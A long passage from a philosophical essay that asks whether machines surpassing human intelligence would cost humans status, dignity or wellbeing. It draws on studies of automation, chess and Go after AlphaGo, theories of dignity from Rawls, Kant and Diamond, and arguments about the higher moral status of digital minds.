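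People seem to react differently even to losing a job when a machine replaces them. HCAMag's *Replaced by a robot?* reports a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Erasmus University. People generally saw automation as a threat to employment, but when their own jobs were at stake, they were less upset about losing them to a robot than to another person. The researchers explained that losing a job to another person does more damage to a worker's self-worth, although losing it to a robot does more damage to her economic prospects. If they are right, much of people's fear of machines at work has little to do with status.

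However, HIIG's *Emotionless competition at work* reports that people do compare themselves with machines, and that those whom an AI outperforms begin to doubt both their own abilities and the technology. For *If machines outperform humans* (2024), Grundke put 104 people in a laboratory with a small humanoid robot called NAO and had another 589 interact online with a simulated AI. Participants felt their status was threatened when the machine could do job-relevant tasks better than humans. Grundke had expected threatened people to avoid the machine, but those who felt more threatened were more willing to work with it. Perhaps they felt something closer to respect for a capable colleague than to humiliation.

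Machines can also change how people rank one another. Darden School of Business' *Robots at the helm* describes research on workers managed by an algorithm. These workers feel that their own standing has fallen, and other people also give them less status, apparently because they assume that work under an algorithm must be simple. This loss of status is real, but it comes from what being managed by software suggests about a job, so a machine that managed nobody would not cause it, however intelligent it was.

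Parents and teachers are often glad when a younger person surpasses them. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, players say that a pupil who beats his teacher in an official game has repaid a kindness. The Korean Go master Cho Hun-hyun took in a boy called Lee Chang-ho as a live-in pupil in 1984, and by 1990 Lee had started to win titles from him. Being surpassed probably hurts teachers sometimes, but they don't inevitably resent it.

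A defender of rank can reply that the teacher does lose something but gains more from the pupil's success. Parents' gladness at being surpassed by their children doesn't rule this out. We would think badly of a mathematician who wished her daughter slightly less clever, but that doesn't rule it out either, because a loss can be real even when it would be wrong to prevent it. A silver medallist has a real loss, for example, even though it would have been wrong to stop the winner. Still, the cases of the teacher and the parents show that the same fall in rank can be welcome or bitter depending on who overtakes us and what they mean to us. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in 1988. Someone who thinks of them that way may be proud of them, while someone else may see them as intruders, even if both agree that the machines rank first.

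### Chess and Go after the machines

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and a phone can now beat any human player. Yet millions of people took up chess after machines had already been better at it for two decades, which suggests that the value of playing doesn't depend on humans being the best. Chess.com, the largest site for online play, announced its hundred-millionth member in December 2022 and its two-hundred-millionth in 2025. These figures count accounts, many of them idle, and the internet, the pandemic and the 2020 television series *The Queen's Gambit* explain much of the growth. People also still watch top events, often with a computer's evaluation on the screen that lets them see the players' mistakes immediately.

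The loss was greater for some players of Go, an East Asian board game that computers took much longer to master. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation, four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He said that even if he became the best player, there would be an entity that nobody could defeat, and he later said he had stopped enjoying the game. He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean professional association, so AlphaGo may not have been his only reason for retiring.

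Lee Sedol is good evidence that losing first place can harm a person. He lost a source of pleasure, which is a harm according to hedonism, and he had organized his life since childhood around becoming the best at Go, so his disappointment matters even on the Success Theory. But Lee was an individual at the top of one activity. Someone who played Go only on Sundays was already far worse than Lee before 2016, so their own rank barely changed when a computer surpassed him.

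Even among professionals, most kept playing Go after programs surpassed them. Shin Jin-seo, who became the world's top-ranked player, has a nickname that combines his surname with the Korean for "artificial intelligence", because his moves so often match the computer's. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (*PNAS*, 2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. Players made significantly better moves after superhuman programs arrived. They also tried more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these tended to be better than earlier novel moves.

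The study is biased because a program does the grading, so a player who memorizes the openings that programs play will score well. But memorization probably doesn't explain the whole gain, and a professional who understands the board better than her predecessors did has gained something that perfectionists value, even though she now ranks below a machine. Machine superiority has not made Go more popular, though. The number of players in Japan had been falling for decades before AlphaGo and has kept falling since.

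### Experiments on threatened distinctiveness

Chess and Go players have had years to adjust to machines that outplay them. Psychologists have also tested people's immediate reactions to reading that machines are catching up. Much of this research draws on social identity theory, the idea that people get part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to and want those groups to be distinct from others. When another group catches up, people may respond by changing which qualities they treat as important.

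*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how two Stanford psychologists, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, tested for this response. They listed twenty human attributes, ten that AI shares, such as logic, language and memory, and ten that people regard as distinctively human, such as humour, morality and love. In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher but, contrary to the researchers' prediction, did not rate the shared ones lower. Santoro and Monin ran four such experiments with nearly 5,000 participants, all in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. They ask whether people who now use these tools every day still feel threatened.

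*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025) reached a different result in three experiments on agency with 920 Chinese participants. Agency here means the capacity to think and act, including planning and communication. In the first experiment, 240 people read that robots such as ChatGPT have remarkable agency, read that robots have very little, or read nothing. They then rated seven abilities from 1 ("more essential for robots") to 7 ("more essential for humans"). The average rating was 4.65 among those who read about capable robots, 5.01 among those who read nothing and 5.20 among those who read about limited robots. The first two groups differed by 0.46 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

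The second experiment, with 350 people, replicated the effect at a similar size. Readers of the high-agency text were also much more likely to say that the line between humans and machines was blurring (a difference of 0.84 standard deviations). In the third, 330 people were told either that robots' behaviour proves they have agency like ours or that the resemblance is superficial. The effect on the ratings was only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The ratings of feelings and desires did not change in either experiment.

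The results may differ from Santoro and Monin's because of the choice of traits. Their list included computation and sound detection, which the 2025 paper suggests people had long associated with machines, so ratings of those traits had little room to fall. The wording of the scale suggests a simpler explanation. Someone who learns that robots are good at planning has a reason to rate planning further from the "humans" end of the scale, even if she thinks it matters to human life as much as ever. The average rating also remained above the midpoint of 4, so participants still considered these abilities more essential for humans than for robots.

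Other studies measure the feeling of threat more directly, but most don't separate loss of rank from other threats. *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) links robots' autonomy to perceived threats to human identity and uniqueness, but also to safety and resources. *As robots threaten our jobs and identity* (Dolan, 2026) reports three experiments, with 270, 400 and 458 Chinese participants, in which a threat from robots made people favour strict hierarchies among humans. In the first two, the threatening article was about robots taking jobs. The effect disappeared when participants wrote about a time they had felt in control, and in the third experiment it disappeared when they read that society had robust laws for dealing with AI. Neither intervention made the robots less capable, so it is hard to see why either would have helped if the problem had been loss of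 rank.

*AI induced dehumanization* reports that when people see a humanlike mind in a machine, they judge other humans to be less human and treat them worse. The effect is weaker when the machine seems to have only high cognitive ability, or has abilities that no human could have. So a machine that seems to have feelings may threaten people's regard for one another more than one that is only much smarter than they are.

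### Whose status is at stake

People have not shared the status attached to intelligence equally, although talk of "humanity" losing it suggests that they did. Jorion, in *L’évolution de l’intelligence artificielle et l’avenir de l’humanité*, argues that intelligence has always been a title as well as a faculty, and that societies used it to rank people and to justify giving some of them more prestige, income and power. When noble birth stopped being enough, examinations and diplomas took over. In his view, AI has now ruined this second aristocracy by making reasoning and analysis available on any phone at almost no cost.

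Ranking people by intelligence has done some of them serious harm. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilize Carrie Buck, a young woman whom the state had labelled feeble-minded. Schneider cites the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter, who argued from her study of colonial cultures that the "humanity" whose rights Europeans proclaimed never included all humans and depended on some people ranking below others. For those at the bottom of such a ranking, belonging to the most intelligent species on Earth did not bring much esteem. A professor whose income and reputation depend on being cleverer than other people has more to lose, and professors write a large share of the books and articles about machines displacing humans as the most intelligent. This is a reason to check whether a loss they attribute to the species is mostly their own, though it does not make them wrong.

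Machines may not end the ranking of people by intellect. A machine that outranks everyone does not change how people rank against each other, and the experiments Dolan reports suggest that people who feel threatened by robots may want more hierarchy among humans. Jorion's claim about diplomas is stronger, because an employer who cannot tell a student's work from a machine's has less reason to reward the student for it. Monin guesses that employers will increasingly look for interpersonal skills. Simmons wonders whether lawyers might then earn less and caregivers more, but notes that cognitive skills still bring high status and pay. If this change happened, some people would gain status and others would lose it, so it would not be a loss to humans as such.

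### Humiliation and self-image

People can feel humiliated when they have lost nothing. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* defines identity threat as what people feel when they take an experience as a sign of "potential harm to the value, meanings, or enactment of an identity". This judgment can be wrong, as when a man mishears a joke and thinks his colleagues are mocking him. To check it, we have to look at whether the thing he fears for has been harmed.

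Status requires somebody who gives esteem. A champion who loses her title loses the admiration of others, but humanity has had no comparable audience, because the only beings known to have thought highly of the human intellect are humans. (People who believe in gods may add another audience, but not one that ranked humans first.) So in the benign case, humans lose esteem only to the extent that they stop esteeming themselves. If a machine proved the Riemann Hypothesis, people could think less of human mathematicians, but they wouldn't have to, since the mathematicians would know as much as they did the day before.

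The machines might become an audience too, the first that can reason better than the people it judges. If they despised humans and said so, people would have a grievance, much like Nagel's betrayed man. But the grievance would be about the machines' contempt, which a superior mind need not feel, and the machines in the example of the far side of the Moon have expressed no opinion of anyone.

Lo Presti (2020), in *Ethical Consequences of Autonomous AI*, argues that autonomous machines threaten only "a certain human way of thinking about what it is to be human", and not human ways of life or human value. He contrasts two accounts of human intelligence. According to a common form of empiricism, intelligence is the ability to sort and respond to information reliably, which humans do in more complex ways than pigeons. A machine that does this better than we do will seem to outrank us in what makes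 us human. Lo Presti prefers normative rationalism, which holds that intelligence is answering to reasons within a community whose members hold each other responsible. On this account, someone who says it is raining in Rio but accepts no obligation to give reasons for saying so does not believe it, whatever is happening in her brain. Faster processing does not by itself give a machine a place in that practice, so Lo Presti concludes that it does not threaten human value.

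His conclusion is more convincing than his argument for it. He concedes that other beings, such as dolphins or Martians, could in principle take part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. A machine might come to take part too, perhaps with better reasons than ours. Humans would then have no special place on either account, but they would still hold one another responsible, keep promises and explain themselves, because a new participant would not exclude the existing ones.

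A damaged self-image can still cause great suffering. A man who bases his self-respect on belonging to the most intelligent species may be miserable when machines surpass it. But a different upbringing could have prevented his misery, even if the machines were just as intelligent. In the case of Nagel's brain-injured man, the injury would still have been a loss for him even if he had been taught beforehand to care less about reasoning.

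## Whether human dignity depends on superior intelligence

People who find clever machines humiliating often say that the machines threaten human dignity. This claim is about more than feelings, because dignity is a worth that obliges others to treat its bearer with respect. If humans had dignity because they were the most intelligent beings around, they could lose it once machines surpassed them, even if the machines were harmless and far away and nobody felt humiliated.

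### Status dignity and intrinsic dignity

Writers on AI use "dignity" in several senses and seldom say which they mean. In *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025) point out that the European Union's AI Act mentions dignity six times without defining it, and that people have used the concept to argue both for and against robots that look after the elderly. They suspect that people often say "dignity" when they have a more specific concern, such as discrimination or the loss of autonomy.

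Dignity can mean either status dignity or intrinsic dignity. Status dignity depends on rank, conduct or the respect of others, so some people have more of it than others, and anyone can lose it. In its original, aristocratic form, it belonged to a nobleman who behaved as his rank required. People can also have it through good manners, or through virtue and a sense of their own worth. Intrinsic dignity is a worth that every human has equally and cannot lose. A prisoner whose guards treat him like an animal still has it, and the guards wrong him by ignoring it.

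Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), distinguishes four senses of dignity, as the Vatican's declaration *Dignitas Infinita* did in 2024. Moral dignity depends on how people use their freedom, so a torturer damages his own. Social dignity depends on the conditions people live in, so a family without clean water lacks some of it. Existential dignity concerns how people experience their lives, which illness, addiction or despair can make unbearable even if they have enough to live on. Ontological dignity belongs to people simply because they exist and God has created and loves them, and nothing can take it away.

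Machines that surpassed humans could damage social dignity by making people poor and existential dignity by making them despair, but the benign case excludes the poverty and most of the despair. Moral dignity depends on conduct, and a machine's intellectual achievements don't make people cruel. Aristocratic dignity is the most exposed because it consists of rank, and if humans rank highest on Earth, the arrival of something nobler might demote them.

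The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has argued that modern human dignity grew out of the aristocratic kind, when societies extended to everyone the respect they had once reserved for nobles. But people need not lose the entitlements of their rank because someone else ranks higher. An English duke had the right to be tried by his fellow peers even though the king outranked him. If human dignity is a rank that entitles people not to be beaten, bought or ignored, humans can keep all of it even if machines rank above them.

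### The argument from the highest capacity

The claim that surpassed humans lose their dignity usually depends on an argument like this:

1. Humans have dignity because they have the highest rational capacity of any beings they know of.
2. Machines will have a higher one.
3. So humans will lose their dignity, or some of it.

The first premise sounds plausible because people often explain why killing a human is worse than killing a frog by saying that humans can reason. But this could mean either that humans can reason and frogs cannot, or that humans reason better than anything else does. As long as humans reasoned better than every creature they had met, both explanations led to the same conclusions, so nobody had to choose between them. Machines make that choice necessary, and the argument works only if people choose the second explanation.

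The premise also has to be about the species, because if each individual needed the highest rational capacity to have dignity, at most one person would have it. Nor can the argument be about intrinsic dignity as philosophers define it. Nobody can lose that kind of dignity, so it cannot depend on humans having the highest rational capacity, which machines could surpass. Someone who thinks that machines will end human dignity must either mean a kind of status dignity or believe that humans never had intrinsic dignity and only ranked highest in rational capacity.

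The second possibility is more troubling. Calling dignity intrinsic does not show that anyone has it, so people who reject the first premise need another explanation of why humans have dignity. Philosophers and theologians have proposed at least four, all of which have drawbacks.

### A line that everyone crosses

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked how people can be equals when their abilities differ so much. He answered with an example from geometry. A point $(x, y)$ lies inside the unit circle if

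$$x^2 + y^2 < 1.$$

The points $(0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.6, 0.7)$ are equally inside the unit circle, even though the first is nearer the centre. Rawls called being inside the circle a range property, one that things have equally as long as they fall within a certain range. He thought the basis of human equality was also a range property, namely having at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of one's own good. On this view, a superintelligent machine with these capacities would have the same equal status as humans, and its arrival would not take that status away from them.

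Allen Buchanan used a similar idea in 2009 to discuss people whom technology might make much cleverer than the rest of us. As Agar (2012) explains in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Buchanan thinks moral status depends on the capacity to reason about what to do, or to hold others to account and answer to them in turn. Above the threshold, how well someone does these things makes no difference to their status. Making a person better at them would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being" with a higher status.

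It is hard to explain why having more of the capacity should stop mattering above the threshold. If reasoning is valuable enough to raise a human above a frog, it seems strange that a further improvement of the same size should add nothing to a person's status. Carter (2011), in *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, tries to explain this by arguing that respecting people requires treating them as opaque, attending only to their outward features as agents. Philosophers call this opacity respect. An election official may check that a voter is an adult citizen, but would insult her by testing whether she understood inflation before handing her a ballot. Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, adds that we can have good reasons to focus on the range property without denying that people differ in the underlying capacity.

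Opacity respect fits the case of superior machines well, because it does not depend on being unable to see differences in ability. A teacher who knows exactly how clever each of her friends is can still decline to grade them. A superintelligence might be able to measure every weakness in a person's reasoning, but if it owed her respect, it would owe her the same restraint. However, Carter's idea explains only how to treat people who meet the threshold for respect. Someone must still assess people's abilities closely enough to tell who meets it, and the idea does not protect those who do not.

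### Autonomy and incomparable worth

Immanuel Kant contrasted dignity with price. If a thing has a price, something of equal value can replace it, but a person has no equivalent. *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity* (Peters, 2025) quotes Kant's description of dignity as "an intrinsic, unconditioned, incomparable worth". If this worth is incomparable, a machine cannot have more of it than a human does.

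Kant grounds human dignity in the rational quality of persons, by which he means autonomy, the capacity to give oneself moral laws and act on them. Peters, a theologian in Berkeley, says that "today we would dub" this quality intelligence, which is misleading. Someone who returns a lost wallet because she thinks she ought to is exercising autonomy fully, even if she could not follow a proof in geometry. In notes from the 1760s, Kant admitted that he had once despised the common people for knowing nothing, and credited Rousseau with teaching him to honour human beings.

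Kant also did not assume that humans were the most intelligent rational beings. In a book on astronomy published in 1755, he speculated that the inhabitants of the outer planets were so intelligent that they would look at Isaac Newton as we look at an ape. His account of dignity, published thirty years later, applies to rational beings in general and gives no special place to the most intelligent.

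Rueda and colleagues cite the philosopher John-Stewart Gordon, who argues that AI systems would also have Kantian dignity if they acquired the right properties. Peters asks whether forcing such machines to serve human ends would be slavery. If so, the people who build them would face a serious problem, but humans would not lose any of their own dignity by sharing it with machines.

One drawback of Kant's account is that some humans lack autonomy. Another is that it may be odd to respect a capacity at all. Dean, in *The peculiar idea of respect for a capacity*, accepts that we should respect everyone, except perhaps the very worst people, but denies that this duty has to come from a capacity everyone shares. Someone who judges actions by their consequences, for instance, might think we should respect everyone because doing so has the best results. This makes the search for a shared capacity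 unnecessary, but it leaves dignity less secure than Kant wanted, because respecting everyone might stop having the best results.

### A worth given by God

According to *Magnifica Humanitas*, humans have dignity because God created them in his own image. Since they did not earn this dignity through their intelligence, they cannot lose it if machines become more intelligent than they are.

Christians have also long believed in angels, whose intellects they considered superior to those of humans. Psalm 8 places humans a little lower than the angels, at least in the translation that most English readers know, and medieval theologians thought that angels understood at once what humans have to work out step by step. Few believers concluded that humans had no dignity. They thought that God cared about humans even though humans were not the cleverest of his creatures.

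Their theology did sometimes rank creatures by intellect, though. Thomas Aquinas, the most influential medieval theologian, thought that creatures bear God's image chiefly through their intellectual nature, and concluded that angels bear it more perfectly than humans do. If he was right and a machine could have an intellect in his sense, the machine might also bear the image more perfectly than humans do. A believer can avoid this conclusion by saying that the image consists in a relationship with God or a task God has given, neither of which depends on how well the creature thinks.

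This explanation works only for people who believe in God, and it leaves open whether God could give the same worth to a machine. Readers who do not accept the encyclical's authority cannot rely on it to settle either matter, though they may agree with all its conclusions about how to treat people.

### What humans are to one another

Harcourt, in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), agrees with the pope that humans have a special dignity, but thinks this dignity needs no theological basis. He starts from the ways people already matter to one another, many of which have nothing to do with cognitive powers. Dementia in a human is a tragedy, while a fault in a machine is a technical failure. People treat a dead body with solemnity even though its intelligence is gone.

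He takes the idea from Cora Diamond's paper "Eating Meat and Eating People" (1978). If people refused to eat one another only because killing is wrong, they should have no objection to eating someone who had died in a car crash. Nearly everyone objects, because they do not see people as food. Diamond, who is a vegetarian, was not defending meat. She thought that philosophers who look for a property that makes humans valuable, such as intelligence, are mistaken. People learn what a human being is partly by giving children names and burying the dead, without first checking whether the child or the corpse has the right property.

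Bernard Williams defended a related view in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published after his death in 2003. He argued that humans matter to one another, which gives them a reason to help each other. He did not claim that they matter more than other creatures from the point of view of the universe, because he thought the universe had no point of view. He imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who are better informed than we are and conclude that the world would be better without us. Williams thought that a human who accepted their reasoning and joined them would have overlooked an important loyalty to other humans.

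Williams's aliens are superior to humans in intellect and impartiality, so his example is close to the worry about machines. If he is right, people may go on caring about one another even if they cannot win an argument with a superintelligence. But his account gives the superintelligence no reason to care about them. It might be attached to other machines instead, and humans could not accuse it of a prejudice that they defend in themselves.

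These accounts also have trouble with people whose responses are cruel. Slave traders entered human beings in their ledgers as cargo. Harcourt calls our specialness to one another "hard-wired" and says that hostile ideologies can keep people from recognizing it, but he then needs a way to tell a corrupted response from a sound one. People can also respond to machines in ways they usually reserve for humans. Harcourt describes a robot that has stopped working as "a piece of rubbish", yet a Buddhist temple in Japan has held funerals for hundreds of Sony's robot dogs. If people came to mourn machines as they mourn each other, such mourning would no longer be unique to humans, but people would not have to mourn one another any less.

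### People with severe cognitive disabilities

Some people have such severe cognitive disabilities that they will never speak, follow an argument or make a plan for next week. Most of us believe they have the same dignity as anyone else. This belief is a problem for anyone who bases dignity on a mental capacity, because some humans lack demanding capacities such as moral reasoning, while many animals share undemanding ones such as the capacity to feel pain.

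The argument from the highest capacity does badly on this test. Consider a woman with a profound intellectual disability whose nurse bathes her every morning. She has no high rational capacity, so on this argument her dignity could come only from belonging to the most intelligent species. Her claim to gentle treatment would then depend on the achievements of mathematicians, and it would weaken when a machine outdid them. It is very hard to believe that her nurse would have less reason to be gentle if a machine settled the Riemann Hypothesis.

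Rawls could include infants, because they will normally develop the capacity he had in mind, but he conceded that people who permanently lack it "may present a difficulty", and he did not try to resolve it. Kantians face the same difficulty with autonomy. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel mentions two possible solutions. Either the threshold is low enough for people with severe disabilities to meet it, or they have full moral status on more complicated grounds, such as belonging to humanity as a whole.

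If dignity requires only a low level of reasoning ability, animals have it too. Basing dignity on belonging to humanity works better, but it changes the theory, because a person then has dignity through her connection to others and not through her own abilities. A defender can say that she belongs to a kind whose members typically reason. They don't have to reason better than everyone else, so she has dignity both before and after machines overtake humans. But this doesn't explain why the abilities typical of other people should determine how we treat her.

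The religious view and Diamond's can both explain the woman's dignity because neither makes dignity depend on a capacity. God can love someone who will never speak, and her family can give her a name and celebrate her birthday. People who are certain that the woman has full dignity therefore have good reason to doubt that intelligence is its source, whether or not machines ever surpass human intelligence.

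### Three routes to a higher moral status

Humans could keep all their dignity and still stop being the beings who matter most. A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake, and most philosophers have assumed that humans have the highest moral status. Schwitzgebel describes three ways a machine might have higher moral status than humans.

If moral status depends on the capacity for pleasure and pain, a machine capable of enormous happiness might count for more than a human. The same could be true of a machine with much more rationality or a much greater capacity for friendship. One obstacle, according to Schwitzgebel, is that we don't treat humans this way. Nobody thinks a moody person deserves more consideration than a placid one because she feels more joy and misery. To count for more, the machine would need either capacities so much greater than ours that the difference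 became one of kind, or larger interests at stake while its formal status stayed equal to ours.

The second route is through a capacity that humans cannot conceive of. A sea turtle can feel pain but cannot understand a moral rule, and it does not know that it lacks this ability. Humans might similarly lack some further property, which Schwitzgebel calls Z, without knowing it. Someone who thinks that moral status has only one source, such as the capacity for pleasure, can reject this possibility, but anyone who already accepts several sources has no clear reason to think that humans have all of them.

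The third possibility arises because machines may be hard to count. Schwitzgebel imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies and later merge. If it splits an hour before an election and merges an hour afterwards, should it have one vote or a hundred? Treating it as one person for some purposes and as more than one for others would give it a partly superhuman standing.

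Greater intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for most of the ways a machine might outrank humans morally. If pleasure is what counts, a machine with little intelligence but intense pleasure might outrank us. A highly intelligent machine that felt nothing might have no interests, and then it would have no moral status. So machines could surpass humans in intelligence without acquiring any moral claim against them.

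In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explain why some machine minds might have stronger claims than ours. A digital mind that runs a thousand times faster than a brain would experience a thousand years in one calendar year. It might also have more intense pleasures and need fewer resources to produce them. Shulman and Bostrom call beings that gain unusually much from resources "super-beneficiaries", and they treat higher moral status as a separate possibility. They do not conclude that humans should give up everything. In one of their examples, digital minds receive 99.99% of all resources and humans receive 0.01%. This split is almost as good for the digital minds as receiving everything, and it could still leave humans far richer than they are now if machines had made the economy large enough.

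Bostrom had earlier argued, in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005), that humans and their enhanced successors could both have dignity. He was answering writers such as Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, who feared that changing human nature would undermine human dignity. Bostrom pointed out that societies had gradually extended full moral status to people they once excluded, and thought they could extend it to posthumans too. He distinguished this status from dignity as a quality, a kind of nobility that posthumans might have more of than we do. His argument makes a good case that recognizing the dignity of newcomers doesn't reduce ours, but it leaves open whether their interests would count for more.

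### One rescuer and two rooms

The practical difference that a higher status would make is clearest in an emergency. Suppose that a fire has trapped a woman in one room and a conscious machine in another, and a firefighter can reach only one of them. As a rough model, let the strength of a claim to rescue be

$$C = w \times s,$$

where $w$ is the weight that moral status gives to a being's interests and $s$ is what it stands to lose, in years of good life. The woman has a weight of 1 and stands to lose 40 years, so her claim is 40.

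| The machine | Weight | Years at stake | Machine's claim | Woman's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal status, equal stake | 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Higher status, equal stake | 3 | 40 | 120 | 40 |
| Equal status, larger stake | 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 40 |

If their claims are equal, the firefighter could toss a coin. In the other two cases he should save the machine, although only one involves a higher moral status. The philosopher Thomas Douglas has stressed this difference between counting for more and having more to lose. Many people who insist that all persons have equal status may overlook that one person can still have a much stronger claim than another. The woman can also have the stronger claim. If the machine made a complete backup five hours before the fire, and restoring it brings back the same individual, the machine loses only those five hours. The woman would lose forty years,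 or about 350,000 hours, so the machine's status would have to count about 70,000 times as much as hers for their claims to be equal.

In the last column, the woman's claim stays at 40 whoever is in the other room. If the firefighter could save both, he would have to, and if he left her to burn for a trivial reason, he would wrong her just as much as if no machine existed. In the unfavourable cases, she loses only priority. Similarly, a patient with a broken wrist may have to wait while doctors treat someone else's heart attack. The wait is bad for him, but it does not mean that the doctors think less of him as a person.

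Killing raises a harder problem than rescue. Philosophers often say that persons are inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them to benefit others. According to Agar, Jeff McMahan thinks that inviolability comes in degrees, because it may be permissible to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant to stop the reactor from destroying a town. Suppose that it takes 1,000 human lives to justify sacrificing one person. If a machine's life counted for ten human lives, saving 100 machines would justify sacrificing her, while it would take 10,000 human lives to justify sacrificing a machine. Her protection against being sacrificed for other humans would stay the same, but when machines' lives were at risk, she would have less protection than if she were their equal. This would be a real disadvantage, beyond having lower priority for rescue.

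In the benign case, none of these conflicts occurs. Humans on Earth and machines on the Moon do not compete for firefighters, so a difference in moral status would not affect anybody's life. Humans would not lose a priority they had once exercised, since no such machines existed before, and they would still be rescued from a fire before dogs. If conflicts became common, humans could repeatedly lose out to machines over land, electricity and hospital beds, but most of the harm would come from going without these things rather than from their lower status.

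Agar concludes that we should not create beings with a higher moral status than ours. He calls them "especially morally needy" because their needs should take precedence over our own. Nobody has a duty to create them, and if we never do, there will be no needs for us to neglect. This reason for caution would apply even if humans had no right to come first.

### A suspiciously convenient threshold

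Humans have set a threshold of moral status that excludes every other animal they know, and many add that there can be no higher one. Both claims favor humans. According to Wilson's (2012) summary in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds*, David DeGrazia argues that beings far superior to us would be as justified in ranking themselves above persons as persons are in ranking themselves above animals. Wilson notes that this presupposes that Buchanan is wrong to think all persons have the same moral status.

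Buchanan can reply that he chose the line because being able to answer for one's actions makes a large difference to how others should treat one, not because humans happen to be above it. We can train a dog or put up a fence to keep it out, but we should give a person reasons, and we can blame her if she ignores them. It is hard to think of an equally large change that would follow if she became ten times better at answering for her actions. She might deserve more admiration, but she was already someone to reason with. Buchanan thinks DeGrazia must either say where the next threshold is or give up thresholds altogether. Giving them up would mean that wiser humans outrank less wise ones.

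Agar defends the possibility of a higher threshold with an analogy to language classes. A school may put everyone with a moderate knowledge of Spanish into the intermediate class, although some speak it much better than others, and still have an advanced class. Similarly, all the differences between human reasoners might be too small to affect moral status, while a much larger difference would affect it. He answers the complaint that nobody can describe this higher status by saying that we should expect to be unable to. If the status depends on a kind of reasoning, then understanding that reasoning properly would require being able to do it, just as properly understanding Gödel's incompleteness theorem requires being able to work through the proof's main steps.

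This makes the higher status possible, but explaining why we would see no evidence of it is not evidence that it exists. Agar therefore suggests deferring to superior minds, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1. But mathematicians gain nothing if 0.999… equals 1, and they can give a student a proof to check. A machine that told humans that machines matter more would be judging its own status, and human history shows that sincere people can still be biased in their own favor. Its testimony would be more persuasive if it went against its own interests, for instance if it told us that some other kind of being outranked it.

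If a threshold is convenient for us, we have reason to examine it more carefully, but that doesn't show it is in the wrong place. Buchanan's threshold of accountability is less convenient than it looks, because it excludes infants and some people with severe disabilities, whom most of us are determined to include. There is more reason for suspicion when a threshold matches the species boundary exactly and its defenders claim to have found it by impartial reasoning. Williams would not have minded this suspicion, because he never claimed to be impartial.

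## Whether intelligence makes lives go well

Even if human dignity does not depend on intelligence, much of what is good in people's lives may. The belief that intelligence makes lives go well combines three claims. Intelligence may have final value, or value for its own sake, so that understanding something makes a life better even if nothing comes of it. It may help people get other goods. And it may give them an advantage when they have more of it than others do. A chemist might enjoy understanding a reaction, use her knowledge to clean her village's water, and get a job over a less able rival. A cleverer machine on the Moon would not change her understanding or the clean water, and could threaten only what she gains from being more able than others.

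### Aristotle's function argument

Aristotle gave the most influential argument for the final value of reasoning in his *Nicomachean Ethics*, in the fourth century BC. He asked what *eudaimonia* consists in. Translators usually render the word as "happiness", but it means a life that goes well as a whole. A flute player does well as a flute player by playing well, because playing is his function. If humans have a function simply as humans, Aristotle thought, it must be peculiar to them. Plants also feed and grow, and horses and oxen also perceive, which leaves activity guided by reason. So a human life goes well when a person exercises reason excellently over a complete life. Exercising reason includes courage and fairness as well as theory, since a brave soldier uses reason to govern his fear.

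Machines that reason better than we do would not change the human function Aristotle identified, even though reasoning would no longer be "peculiar" to humans. He found that function by comparing humans with plants and animals, and he believed that the gods reason better than we do. He says in the same work that humans are not the best thing in the universe.

Other objections are more serious. Bernard Williams pointed out that humans also differ from other animals in making fire and killing things for fun, and nobody concludes that a good life consists of these. The argument also infers that being good at something benefits whoever does it, but a good knife does not benefit from cutting well. Nagel's brain-injured man is better evidence that reason matters for its own sake, because we pity him even if he is as happy as before. But he has lost almost all his ability to reason, so his case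 does not show that being slightly cleverer makes a person's life better.

### Socrates, the pig and the oyster

John Stuart Mill thought that only pleasure is good in itself, so he had to explain why a thoughtful life should be better than a comfortable one. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that only people who have experienced two pleasures can judge between them. If nearly all of them prefer one even when it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is the higher pleasure. Mill was confident that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, however contented. He concluded that it is better to be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig, and better to be "Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". He discounted any disagreement from the pig or the fool because they have experienced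 only one of the two lives being compared.

But no judge has lived the pig's life. Socrates has eaten and slept, but only as a human. When he imagines living in a sty, he judges it by his own tastes and finds it dull, whereas the pig may enjoy smells that no human can detect and never misses conversation. Mill also says that a sense of dignity makes people unwilling to sink to a lower kind of life, which suggests that his judges are weighing something besides pleasure. They may also prefer what they are used to, like De Brigard's students.

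A conscious superintelligence could put humans in the position of Mill's pig by refusing to become human for any amount of human pleasure. But it would be no more competent a judge than Socrates, because it would never have lived as a human, just as he never lived as a pig. Even if its verdict were correct, humans would learn only that a better kind of life existed, and a listener would enjoy a string quartet as much as before.

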